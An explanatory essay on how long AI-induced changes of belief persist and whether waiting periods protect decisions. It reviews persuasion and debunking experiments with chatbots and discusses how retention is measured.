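# How long AI-induced changes of belief last, and whether mandatory waiting periods protect decisions from them

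## What a waiting period does to a decision

A *waiting period* is a rule that forbids people to make a decision, or to put it into effect, until a set time has passed. Governments impose waiting periods on serious decisions that are hard to undo. Grossmann (2026), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, lists gun purchases in several US states, abortion, sterilization, marriage, divorce and adoption. Lawmakers mostly meant these rules to prevent impulsive choices. People now also bring serious decisions to AI systems, and a conversation with one can change what they believe. Researchers could sometimes still detect the change months later, as in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Whether a waiting period protects a decision from that influence depends on what happens to the changed belief during the wait.

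In an invented case, a city assembly of 51 members must vote on a contract that hands the city's water supply to a private operator for thirty years. The contract has no exit clause, so the city cannot get out once the mayor signs. Before the vote, each member talks alone with the same AI adviser, which argues for signing. Most members come away more favorable to the contract, though none of them knows whether the adviser is right. The assembly's rules then require everyone to wait thirty days before voting.

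All 51 members used the same adviser. If each had asked a different friend, some friends would have erred in one direction and some in the other, and the vote would have canceled part of the error. A single adviser can push the whole assembly in the same direction, and voting doesn't correct that.

### Belief, attitude and retention

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines *belief* as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Beliefs come in degrees, which formal models represent as numbers from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If an assembly member put the chance of lower water bills at 0.4 before the conversation and 0.7 afterward, their belief has changed.

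Psychologists distinguish beliefs from *attitudes*, which are evaluations. Eagly and Chaiken's *The Psychology of Attitudes* (1993) defines an attitude as a tendency to judge a particular thing with some degree of favor or disfavor. A member may be convinced that bills will fall under private ownership of water and still dislike private ownership, and both the belief and the attitude affect how the member votes.

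The *persuasive effect* of a conversation is the average difference in belief or attitude between people randomly assigned to it and a control group. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), for example, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with written political statements, on a scale in percentage points, and subtracted the average of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 12 points means that participants' average agreement was 12 points higher than the control group's, not that 12% of them changed sides.

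*Retention* is the share of the effect that is still there later. Write E(0) for the persuasive effect immediately after the conversation and E(t) for the effect at a *follow-up*, a later survey of the same participants, t days on. Then

R(t) = E(t) / E(0)

Suppose researchers ran the water adviser on a large sample of people resembling the assembly members:

- Right after the conversation, average support is 57 with it and 45 without it, so E(0) = 12 points.
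- Thirty days later, average support is 51 with it and 45 without it, so E(30) = 6 points and R(30) = 6/12 = 50%.

The same quantity has other names. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) uses a "retention ratio", the follow-up effect divided by the immediate one. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) treats persistence as the fraction of the original effect that remains after the treatment ends. *Decay* is the fall in a persuasive effect over time, so zero decay means 100% retention. Retention can exceed 100% if the effect grows after the message. Psychologists call this a *sleeper effect*, and the classic explanation is that people forget a reason they had to distrust the source.

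The ratio is easy to misread because its numerator is a difference between two groups, and either group can move. Suppose local newspapers run stories about burst pipes during the thirty days, and support in the control group climbs from 45 to 51 while support among those who talked to the adviser stays at 57. Retention is again 50%, even though nobody who was persuaded has changed their mind back. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) builds its framework around this point. A simple comparison of people before and after an interaction generally cannot show what the interaction left behind, because people who never had it also change with time, practice and experience.

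Retention is also an average. A value of 50% could mean that everyone lost half of their initial shift, or that half of the persuaded people reverted completely and the rest kept their full shift. The difference could matter in a close vote. Retention doesn't measure the size of the effect either. The effect on a vote depends on the points that remain, R(t) × E(0), and 50% retention leaves 6 points of a 12-point effect but only 1 point of a 2-point effect.

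Every member of the assembly talked to the adviser, so there is no control group. The clerk can poll the members on day zero and again on day thirty, but cannot tell from the two polls how much of any shift came from the adviser's influence wearing off and how much from other things that happened in those thirty days. Whoever sets the length of the wait has to use experiments on other people to estimate how much of the influence lasts.

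### Waiting periods and cancellation rights

A *cooling-off rule* is any rule that puts time between an influence and a binding decision. One kind is a waiting period, and the other is a *cancellation right*, which lets people decide at once and undo the decision within a set time. Many consumer laws give people this right for large purchases. The two are easy to confuse because people call both "cooling-off periods" in everyday speech.

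Grossmann's experiment tests two kinds of waiting period separately. In the Delay condition, a player learns the rules of a risky game and has to wait a day before choosing. In the Undo condition, the player chooses at once and may revise the choice the next day. Both players get a night to think, but the player in Undo has already made a choice.

Article 14(6) of the EU's Mortgage Credit Directive allows both forms for the same decision. It requires member states to give borrowers at least seven days to compare offers, assess their implications and make an informed decision. A state may provide those days as a reflection period before the contract, a right of withdrawal after it, or a combination of the two. During a reflection period, the lender's offer stays binding and the borrower may accept it at any time. Waiting is therefore optional unless the state also uses the article's option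 to bar acceptance for up to the first ten days.

For a decision made under persuasion, the main difference between a waiting period and a cancellation right is that people who do nothing stay free under a waiting period but stay bound under a cancellation right. A cancellation right lets people decide while the influence is strongest. If the influence later fades, they must notice that they now think differently and then go to the trouble of canceling.

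The water contract cannot have a cancellation right, since nobody can undo it after signature. The assembly could still vote now and let the mayor sign on day thirty unless the members revoke their vote. This is a waiting period by the definition above, because the decision takes effect after a delay. In practice it works much like a cancellation right, because members whose enthusiasm has cooled would have to get a motion onto the agenda and publicly reverse themselves.

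### Four routes from a delay to a different decision

Time does nothing to a decision by itself. Something has to change during the wait, and there are four candidates.

**Strong emotion subsides.** This is the oldest rationale for waiting periods. Elster (2010), in *Explaining social behavior*, writes that emotions tend to fade quickly, so almost any obstacle to acting at once can be a remedy, and that public authorities count on this when they require people to wait. He adds that people rarely impose such delays on themselves to counteract passion, perhaps because they lack the means, which is an argument for making the delay mandatory. But a delay can help in this way only if the person is feeling a strong emotion. If the AI adviser told a member about children falling ill from old pipes, and she wanted to sign that same evening, a month may well calm her, whereas a member who was calmly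 briefed on borrowing costs has little emotion to subside.

**The influence itself can fade**, even when no emotion is involved. A member may forget the adviser's figures or how its argument went, and so drift back toward his earlier view. R(t) describes this process.

**New information or counter-argument arrives.** *Counter-persuasion* is evidence or argument for the other side, given after the first persuasive message. The member changes her view because she learns something new, for example that a neighboring city signed a similar contract and regretted it. The mortgage law works this way by giving borrowers time to compare offers. A delay only provides the time, so someone still has to produce the information, and the people deciding have to take it in.

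The effects of forgetting and new information are hard to measure separately. Between the conversation and the follow-up, participants go home, read the news and talk to their families. If 50% of the change in belief remains at follow-up, the lost half may be due partly to forgetting and partly to information that contradicted what they heard in the conversation. A rule-maker who attributes the whole loss to forgetting will expect too much from time alone.

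A waiting period also gives other people time to check the decision. An auditor can go through the operator's accounts, a journalist can ask who supplied the adviser with its data, and residents can organize. Some of what they find will reach the members as new information. Checking can also change the outcome without changing any member's opinion, if a court, a regulator or a second chamber has the power to stop the contract. This is part of the case for an upper house. In *The Federalist 63* (1788), an essay defending the proposed US Senate, James Madison argued that a people stirred by passion or misled by "artful misrepresentations" may demand measures that they will later condemn, and that a "temperate and respectable body of citizens" could suspend the decision until reason and truth prevailed again. Posner and Gersen (2007) make a related argument in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*.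 They argue that rules about when legislatures may act can reduce agency problems, in which representatives serve their own ends at the public's expense, and can mitigate failures in deliberation.

The checkers for the water contract have to come from outside the group, because any colleague a member asks for a second opinion will have had the same conversation with the same adviser.

### When the influence does not fade

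If R(30) is 100%, the adviser's influence is as strong on the day of the vote as it was on the first day.

| Route | What it needs during the wait | What remains at a retention of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Strong emotion subsides | Time | The urge to act at once may pass, but the changed belief or attitude stays |
| The influence fades | Time | Nothing |
| New information or counter-argument arrives | Someone who supplies it, and deciders who attend to it | Open, though it now has to overcome the influence at full strength |
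| Other people check | Access, competence, and a way to inform or stop the deciders | Open |

The upper two routes need only the passage of time. In an *empty wait*, a waiting period with no requirement except that time passes, they are the only routes that can be relied on. If the members were calm to begin with and retention is complete, the city gets the same vote after an empty wait of thirty days as it would have had on day zero, unless somebody happens to bring news in the meantime. A longer empty wait does no better as long as retention stays the same.

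Madison's argument for a senate also depends on how long errors last. He wrote of the people's "temporary errors and delusions", and a pause protects the public from errors that are temporary. Later in the essay he conceded that the size of the American republic, which protected it from some dangers, would also leave its people "for a longer time" under misrepresentations spread by self-interested men. He offered this as a further reason to have a senate, but it is equally a reason to ask how long an error lasts before setting the length of a pause.

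### Fading is neutral between truth and error

A delay that weakens the effect of manipulation also weakens the effect of good advice, so fading is a gain only if the adviser misled the members. E(t) and R(t) are computed from survey answers and do not measure whether the persuasive message was true. If the adviser was right that the old pipes will fail within ten years and that the city cannot afford to replace them, then a retention of 50% means that the assembly has lost half of the benefit of a sound argument.

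When an empty wait works through fading, it moves people back toward the opinions they held before the conversation. This helps when those earlier opinions were better than the new ones, but an assembly that knew little about water pipes at the start drifts back toward its uninformed opinions.

Imposing the delay only after manipulative conversations would not fully solve this problem. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define rational persuasion as supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation as exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information. They say the two are hard to separate in practice because one conversation often contains both. For example, a fitness coach might cite the proven health benefits of exercise and shame the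 client about his body in the same session. Even a perfect test for manipulation would not be enough, since rational persuasion can end badly when the listener lacks a crucial fact. In another of their examples, good reasons persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, but that person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

Forgetting works the same way whether a claim is true or false. Beliefs based on sound arguments may still last longer, because later experience keeps confirming them, but that is an empirical question. If they do, much of the difference comes from the confirming evidence, which is new information. Counter-arguments and outside checks can also respond to whether a claim is true. An engineer who opens up a stretch of pipe, for example, will see whether it is sound or rotten.

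### What delay adds when retention is high

A fair test of delay compares a vote after thirty days with a vote on the first day, held after every argument and check that fits into that day. Comparing it with a day-zero vote that lacks those steps overstates the effect of the delay. If the thirty days include a public hearing that changes the result, the hearing may account for the entire change, and the assembly could have held it on the first evening and voted before going home.

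By that measure, when most of the change in belief lasts through the waiting period, the delay helps only if the useful work takes time. An opponent of the contract can state her case in an hour. But auditors may need three weeks to test the operator's cost figures, and a resident whose objection would have changed the vote may not hear of the contract until the second week.

But Grossmann notes that a waiting period delays everyone who wants to act, including people who had already thought the matter through. In the city's case, the pipes keep aging during the wait. If people still hold nearly all of an AI-induced change of belief when the wait ends, the question for anyone who designs or judges such a rule is what those people gained by waiting that they could not have had on the first day, and whether it was worth the time.

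## How long AI corrections of false beliefs last

Much of the evidence on how long belief changes last comes from experiments in which an AI system argues people out of a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory or a popular myth about the brain, and researchers ask about the belief again weeks or months later. A lasting change is good in these experiments because the belief moved toward the truth, but it also suggests that time alone may not undo an AI's influence.

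### Two months after a conversation about a conspiracy theory

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, September 2024) reports the best-known of these experiments. The researchers recruited Americans from an online pool of paid survey-takers, with quotas that matched the US census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analyzed only believers, leaving out people who named no real conspiracy theory, those who rated their theory below 50, and those whose view the AI had summarized inaccurately. This left 774 participants in the first study.

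The researchers randomly assigned 60% of participants to discuss their own theory with GPT-4 Turbo. They instructed the model to persuade each participant to give up the belief, and gave it the participant's stated reasons and rating so that it could answer those reasons directly. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI. After three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes on average, they rated the same sentence again. The other 40%, the control group, had a conversation of the same length with the same model about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats.

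Belief fell by 21% in the treatment group and by 1% in the control group. The persuasive effect was 16.8 points (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). After the conversation, 27% of treated participants rated their theory below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of controls. A second study with new participants found an effect of 12.3 points. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims sampled from the AI's messages as true and one as misleading, so the AI persuaded people with mostly accurate arguments. AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories, but this experiment doesn't show whether those changes last as long.

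The researchers followed up only the first study. Of its 774 participants, 631 (82%) answered a short survey with the same questions ten days later, and 529 (68%) did so after two months. Belief had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. The estimated change over two months was 0.03 points, with an interval from −2.24 to 2.31. Costello and colleagues concluded that the effect persisted "virtually undiminished" and attributed this to participants having seriously considered the evidence.

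The follow-ups also covered fifteen well-known conspiracy theories. Among those that a participant had believed at the start but had not discussed with the AI, average belief fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and by 3.3 points in the control group, a difference of 6.1. After two months the difference was 5.3 points, a retention of about 88%. The control group had only chatted about dogs or firefighters, yet its belief also fell, and such changes in control groups matter a good deal for interpreting retention figures.

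### The correction of 2026

In June 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article, a notice warning readers of problems still under review. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the authors had found that the screening rules described in the article did not match those in their analysis code. An error in merging code had also added extra rows to the public dataset. The authors told the journal that a corrected analysis matched the original results in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

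The accepted manuscript contains some inconsistencies. The first study began with 1,190 people, and subtracting the listed exclusions leaves 753, not 774, unless some people fell under two exclusions. The manuscript puts dropout at the ten-day survey at about 16%, but 631 people remaining out of 774 means 18%. It also gives a ten-day change of 0.63 points with an interval centered on −0.63. None of these inconsistencies would overturn the result, but they affect the numbers needed to estimate retention.

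Costello, Pennycook and Rand published corrected data on September 29, 2026, as an update to their 2024 archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The corrected samples contain 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second, and the primary analyses use the 2,044 who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The archive's summary still reports that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect remained after two months, but it does not restate the follow-up estimates, so the interval of roughly ±2.3 points comes from the analysis before the correction. Because the correction removed only 26 people from the first study and kept the original rules about whom to count at follow-up, a large change in retention would be surprising.

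Outside checks have so far concerned the immediate effect. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for its article *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College, but he did not say whether the change lasted.

Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, studied visitors to a public website where the original team lets anyone hold a debunking conversation. Among those who finished and shared their data, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. These visitors were mostly highly educated Democrats who had come of their own accord, and there was no control group. The analysis supports the claim that such conversations often lower belief outside a paid experiment, but it doesn't show how long the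 reduction lasts because the visitors were not surveyed again later.

### Why "no significant change" is not the same as no decay

A test that finds no significant change shows that the data are compatible with zero change. They are also compatible with every other value inside the confidence interval. At two months the interval reached 2.31 points. If average belief in the treatment group had climbed back by that much while the control group stayed put, the effect would have shrunk from 16.8 to about 14.5 points, and

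R(60) = 14.5 / 16.8 ≈ 86%

So the experiment is consistent with a loss of up to about 14%. That is good evidence against rapid fading, and a rule-maker shouldn't expect half of the influence to be gone after two months. But it doesn't establish that nothing faded. To support that claim, researchers would have to name in advance the smallest loss that matters, such as 10%, and then show that the interval excludes losses that large.

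As Costello and colleagues describe their test, it checked whether belief moved after the conversation. But retention also falls when the control group moves toward the treatment group. A 5-point drop in the control group's belief would have been enough to cut retention to 70%.

People also make the opposite mistake of assuming that an effect has disappeared because it is no longer statistically significant. An example comes from eight experiments on how long written fact-checks, made without AI, kept working. They ran during the 2020 US election campaign and had 17,629 participants. The published article put retention at 66% after one week and 50% after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lowers these figures to 48.9% and 34.3%, partly because a copying error had made the code analyze the wrong survey wave.

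The corrected estimate of how much of the effect remained after more than two weeks is not distinguishable from zero, but its interval runs from −7% to 76%, so the effect may have vanished or three quarters of it may have remained. This estimate is an average, and results differed greatly between topics. Of the six corrections tracked for this long, five had worked at first, and only one of those still had a detectable effect, which had hardly decayed.

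### Comparing the groups again at follow-up

A more recent study shows that estimates of persistence depend heavily on how researchers measure it. In September 2025 a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, at a university event in Utah. About a week later, Costello, Rabb and colleagues recruited 1,042 Americans who held conspiratorial views of the killing (*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, 2026). Half talked to Google's Gemini Pro 2.5, which the researchers had instructed to debunk their theory. A quarter read a list of checked facts, and a quarter debated cats and dogs with the same model. The debunking conversation lowered belief in the participant's own theory by 7.5 points relative to the pet debate and by 6.5 points relative to the list of facts.

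About a month later, 872 of these people took another survey about a shooting and arson attack at a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan, which had happened since the first survey, and about general claims, such as that small secret groups control world politics. It had no questions about Kirk, so the study measures whether people's skepticism carried over to other beliefs, not whether they kept their original change in belief. It is useful here because the researchers applied two methods to the same people and got different answers.

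The first method is the randomized difference at follow-up. Researchers subtract the control group's average later belief from the treatment group's, including everyone assigned to each group, and adjust for belief at the start. If the survey repeats the original question, this difference is E(t). Because participants were assigned to conversations at random, news, second thoughts and bad moods affect both groups alike and cancel out.

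In the Kirk study, the treatment group was 0.46 points lower for the church attack, with an interval from 3.30 points lower to 2.37 points higher. For the general claims, the difference was 3.33 points, and the interval only just excluded zero.

This method can miss real effects. The immediate effect was about 7 points. If 30% of it had carried over to beliefs about the church attack, the groups would have differed by about 2 points. That is less than the margin of error of nearly 3 points, so the experiment would usually have found no significant difference. A retention figure is even less certain, because it divides one uncertain number by another.

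An earlier experiment by the same team, run after a gunman wounded Donald Trump in July 2024, gave a more positive result. Two months after the debunking conversations, police found another gunman on Trump's property. In a follow-up survey after this second incident, the treatment group had about half the control group's odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about it. But only 270 believers returned for that survey, and the team had not registered its analysis plan in advance. The Kirk follow-up, which was larger and registered in advance, found no such difference for the church attack.

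### People who do not come back

The randomized comparison assumes that the people who return for the follow-up are still comparable across groups and still typical of those who started. Attrition, the loss of participants between the first survey and the follow-up, can make either assumption false.

Suppose a conversation moves 100 people by 12 points each. A month later, 60 of them hold the whole change and 40 have gone back to where they started, so the true average change is 7.2 points and retention is 60%. If half of the 40 skip the follow-up, the researchers see 60 people with the whole change and 20 with none, so the average change appears to be 9 points and retention appears to be 75%.

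Researchers usually check for this by comparing the initial beliefs of participants who returned with those of participants who did not. Costello and colleagues did so and found no significant difference. The check is useful, but it would not detect the problem in the example, where the two kinds of people differ only in what happened to them after the conversation.

In a harsher check, Costello and colleagues recalculated the effect as if all the dropouts had returned to their original belief, and still found 12.7 points, or 76% of the immediate effect. They give the missing share in this calculation as 14%, which fits the ten-day survey better than the two-month one, when almost a third were missing. A rough calculation for two months, in which the 68% who answered kept the full 16.8 points and the rest kept nothing, gives an average of about 11.5 points, or about 68% of the immediate effect.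 So most of the effect remained even under an assumption that is surely too pessimistic.

In the Kirk study, Costello, Rabb and colleagues also checked whether participants who returned for the follow-up had initially responded differently to the conversation from those who did not. They found a difference on one of four measures. Treated participants who returned were somewhat less inclined to suspect a cover-up than treated participants who did not, while the reverse was true among controls. This kind of selection exaggerates the difference between the treated and control groups.

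The researchers corrected for dropout by giving more weight to returning participants who resembled those who dropped out. With this weighting, the difference on general conspiracy claims shrank from 3.33 to 2.34 points and was no longer significant. The weights use only what the researchers measured before people left, so they cannot correct for someone who changed their mind during the month and then ignored the survey.

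Another technique, known as Lee bounds, does not require knowing why people left. In the Kirk study, 86% of the treatment group and 82% of the controls returned. The method removes the surplus returners from the treatment group in two alternative ways, once by discarding the most conspiratorial members and once by discarding the least conspiratorial. This gives the lowest and highest possible effects, which were 1.1 and 5.7 points for the general claims. With sampling error added, the range included zero, so even a gap of four percentage points in return rates was enough to leave the conclusion open.

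Some participants also quit during the first session, and arguing with an AI can cause them to leave. In the Trump experiment, 32 participants quit during the debunking condition, 3 during the debate about pets and none while reading facts. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues report losing between about 4% and 15% of participants, depending on the version of the conversation, in *Supplementary Materials for Dialogues on Democracy*, which accompanies a study of AI conversations about fraud in the 2020 US election. If the AI was failing to persuade the people who quit, the initial effect, E(0), is overestimated. Both teams ran analyses that treated participants who quit as having kept their initial rating.

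All 51 members of the assembly vote on the water contract, including those who would have ignored a survey invitation, so the voting data have no such gap.

### Following each person's change

The second method in the Kirk study asks whether people whose belief moved more during the conversation still differed from the others later. It came from earlier work on AI conversations with voters by Lin and colleagues. Write B(before) and B(after) for a person's ratings on either side of the conversation and B(t) for the rating at follow-up. The researchers fit the equation

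B(t) = a + b × B(before) + c × B(after)

to all participants together. The number of interest is c, the persistence coefficient. Take two people who both began at 80, one of whom ended the conversation at 60 while the other stayed at 80. If people like the first are on average 10 points below people like the second a month later, half of the 20-point gap has survived and c is 0.5.

In the Kirk study, the coefficient was 12% for beliefs about the church attack and 19% for the general claims, both statistically significant. The randomized comparison had detected no effect for the church attack. The coefficient is more sensitive because it also uses differences within the treatment group, between people the AI persuaded and people it did not. Participants whose beliefs never changed have no change that could last, so including many of them in a plain average makes a lasting effect harder to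 detect.

The researchers randomly assigned people to conversations, but they could not randomly assign who would be persuaded. Anything that affects the ratings both after the conversation and at follow-up, but is not fully reflected in the rating before it, will therefore distort the coefficient. Costello, Rabb and colleagues consider such influences unlikely because only a few minutes separated the first two ratings, but they still call the result only suggestive.

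Imprecise answers alone can cause the problem, however little time passes between them. If people never change their minds but answer the same question three times, each time a few points too high or too low at random, their first and second answers predict the third equally well. The equation therefore gives each of those two answers a weight of just under one half, and c seems to show almost 50% persistence even though no belief has changed.

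In a real experiment the distortion is probably smaller, since the conversation causes much of the variation in the second answer and many people will repeat the number they gave a few minutes earlier. But its size is hard to know. The coefficient in the Kirk study did not differ significantly between people who had the debunking conversation and people who had not. The researchers expected this because they thought any immediate change should persist to some extent, whatever caused it. But the same pattern would appear if the first rating poorly measured stable differences between people.

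Random error can also lower the coefficient. If someone accidentally enters the wrong second rating, the error counts as a change of belief that is gone by the follow-up. The coefficient cannot detect a sleeper effect, a change that appears only later, because that change is not part of the immediate one. Costello, Rabb and colleagues looked for a delayed effect separately and found no significant one.

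The randomized difference is the safer basis for judging a waiting period when the sample is large and most people return, because it measures what the conversation caused. In a small study, the coefficient is a useful additional check. When a headline gives a percentage for how much of an AI's influence lasted, it helps to know which of these two measures it uses.

### When the control group moves

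For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans in January 2025 who endorsed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. Some talked with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to debunk the theory, while a control group discussed working from home with it. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points relative to the control group. Between 35 and 44 days later, 896 participants rated the same statement again. One measure of persistence gives 49% and another gives 80%.

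In the treatment group, average belief fell from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 right after it, then rose to 70.3 at follow-up. It was still 12.0 points below its starting level, which is 80% of the initial 14.9-point drop. The persistence coefficient, however, was 49%.

Rabb and colleagues explain the gap mainly by the fall in the control group's belief over the month, which is regression to the mean. The researchers had admitted people because they gave a conspiracy theory a high rating, and some of them had rated it higher that day than they usually would. A month later, these people gave a more typical rating. The same thing must have happened in the treatment group, so part of its lower rating at follow-up would have happened without any conversation. If the drift was 5.6 points, for example, the remaining persuasive effect would be 12.0 − 5.6 = 6.4 points, which is 49% of 13.1.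 The 80% figure includes this drift in the AI's effect.

The 49% estimate is less certain than its interval of 45% to 53% suggests, because noisy answers alone can produce a coefficient near one half. But the randomized groups still differed significantly in belief at follow-up, so some effect did last. The evidence on attitudes is weaker. Among participants who began with an unfavorable view of Jews, the conversation made that view more favorable, and the coefficient implied that 53% of the improvement remained a month later. But in this smaller group, the randomized groups did not differ significantly at follow-up, so the 53% depends on the assumptions behind the coefficient.

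This experiment also had a third group, which helps test whether participants merely told researchers what they seemed to want to hear. This group read a statement that called their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory but gave no arguments against it. They could guess the purpose of the study as easily as the other participants. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 9.3 points more than the statement did, so a wish to please the researchers could explain at most about 4 of the 13.1 points.

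Such answers could bias measured retention in either direction. If participants exaggerate their change of belief out of politeness right after the conversation but no longer do so a month later, the real change will seem to fade faster than it does. If they remember their earlier answers and want to appear consistent, it will seem to last longer than it does. Costello, Rabb and colleagues think it implausible that anyone would remember after one or two months what they thought the researchers wanted, and they cite earlier experiments that found little sign of people answering to please researchers in anonymous online surveys.

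### AI tutoring against a textbook

In the experiments so far, the control group mostly received no correction, or only a short one. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, a preprint that has not gone through peer review, compared an AI conversation with a good ordinary correction and followed both for two months. They asked 375 participants to rate sixteen myths about psychology, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, and picked the one each participant believed most strongly. One group discussed that myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for three rounds. Another read a textbook-style passage about it, of similar length, and a control group talked with the AI about an unrelated topic. These are the average ratings of the chosen myth, from 0 to 100, among people who completed every survey:

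| Group | Before | Right after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation about the myth | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| AI conversation on another topic | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

Subtracting the first row from the last gives the effect of AI tutoring. It was 33.1 points right after the conversation, 27.4 points at ten days and 18.3 points at two months, so 83% of the effect remained at ten days and 55% at two months. The textbook's effect fell from 23.2 to 13.9 to 8.9 points, so 60% and then 38% remained. Adjusting for initial beliefs changes these numbers only a little.

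Two thirds of the shrinkage in the effect came from the control group, who had never received a correction. Between the end of the session and the two-month survey, belief rose by 4.8 points among the tutored participants and fell by 10.0 among the controls. Regression to the mean is a likely cause here too, since the researchers had chosen each person's highest-rated myth. Some controls may also have looked up the answers after rating sixteen dubious claims about the mind.

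Uneven dropout makes these results somewhat less certain. By two months, 20% of the control group had dropped out, compared with 11% of the tutored group and 8% of the textbook readers. If the controls who left were the ones who still believed the myth, their leaving would account for part of the fall in the last row.

After adjustment, AI tutoring led the textbook by 9.8 points at first, 12.2 points at ten days and 8.1 points at two months. Corbett and Tangen say that AI tutoring had an advantage at ten days and that the two corrections had converged by two months. They describe the results as converging mostly because the two-month lead is not statistically significant. Its interval runs from 1.1 points in the textbook's favor to 17.3 points in the AI's favor, a range that also includes both earlier leads. The lead did narrow after ten days, but at two months it was still an estimated 83%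 of its original size. Measured against the control group, the AI correction in this sample kept a larger share of its effect than the textbook did.

Corbett and Tangen offer two explanations for why the lead shrank, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Brief corrections, even personalized ones, may need to be repeated to last. Or the conversation may have worked partly by making the correct account feel clear and easy to follow, an impression that fades unless people's thinking changes more deeply.

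Corbett and Tangen adapted their survey from Costello and colleagues and kept the same three rounds and intervals, but they found that 55% of the effect remained at two months, compared with close to 100% in the earlier study. The subject may explain some of the difference, since Corbett and Tangen describe psychology myths as isolated factual errors, while conspiracy theories often belong to a wider view of the world. The measurements probably explain some of it too. Costello and colleagues tested whether participants' beliefs changed after the conversation, whereas the 55% measures the gap between tutored participants and a control group, which shrank partly because the control group's belief in the myths also fell. Compared with their own beliefs before the tutoring, the tutored participants kept 88% of their initial drop at two months.

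That count is the wrong measure of what an AI caused, but it does describe the people who would be voting. In all three experiments that asked about the same belief again after a month or more, the average rating of the people who had talked to the AI moved back by less than a fifth of the original change. A waiting period of that length, with nothing else done during it, would have restored very little of their former belief.

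## How long AI persuasion lasts on politics, values and giving

An assembly member's view of a water contract is more like a political opinion than a belief in a conspiracy theory. No single fact settles whether a private company should run the pipes, and members with the same information can still disagree. Several research teams have tracked such opinions after people discussed them with an AI, in one case for ten months. Most of the change had faded after a month, whereas corrections of conspiracy beliefs had largely held. Other teams studied changes in how people feel about their political opponents, how humble they say they are and how harshly they judge immoral acts. Some of these changes nearly disappeared within a week, while others showed no sign of fading after two weeks.

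### A month later in Britain

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the British participants in their first study one month after the conversations. That study had 29,560 participants and two rounds of conversation. The first round covered ten policy statements from opinion polls, on subjects such as health care, immigration and taxation, and the second drew on a much longer list. The researchers told the model which side to argue for and usually gave it a strategy, such as telling stories or presenting facts and evidence.

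Among participants who talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered both surveys, 36% of the immediate effect remained after a month in the first round and 42% in the second. Both figures were clearly different from zero. Press accounts have put the British figure at about half, higher than either estimate in the researchers' preprint.

Hackenburg and colleagues report that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than a written message from the same model, making it 41% more persuasive. The conversation's immediate effect was therefore about 10 points. Applying the shares above to that effect gives a rough estimate of 4 points remaining after a month.

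These are the most reliable one-month figures on policy opinions, because the study was large and two different sets of issues gave similar results. The same people answered both surveys, so the decline can't come from a change in who took part. But the estimate excludes everyone who skipped the second survey, and it averages over issues on which retention may have differed substantially.

### A month later in the United States

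In the United States, about a third of the effect remained. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had voters talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The researchers recruited 2,306 US citizens and matched them with a chatbot at random, according to a Scimex news briefing, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*

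Lin and colleagues compared people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot with people who had talked to the pro-Trump one, not with people who had a neutral conversation. They asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. Support for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher in the first group, and support for Trump was 2.2 points higher in the second.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the article, reports that the conversation immediately shifted candidate preference by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that roughly one third of that shift, or about one point, remained a month later. This supports the press figure for the United States.

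A one-point effect is hard to detect by comparing groups of this size. Lin and colleagues modeled persistence with the coefficient described in the previous section. As a check, they also ran the model without each person's initial rating. This tends to raise the coefficient, because someone who accidentally entered too low a number at the start then seems to have moved up in both later surveys. The coefficients were 0.54 for intending to vote for Harris and 0.67 for Trump. Lin and colleagues describe these results as similar to their main ones. Estimates of persistence from this experiment thus run from about a third to two thirds, depending on the outcome and the method.

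Lin and colleagues also tried a harsher assumption, that everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned completely to their earlier view. An effect of 0.72 points remained on the 100-point preference scale, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.16. The same three numbers appear in the article's supplement in a list of persistence coefficients, probably through a copying error. Readers could easily take the 0.72 there to mean that 72% of the effect had lasted.

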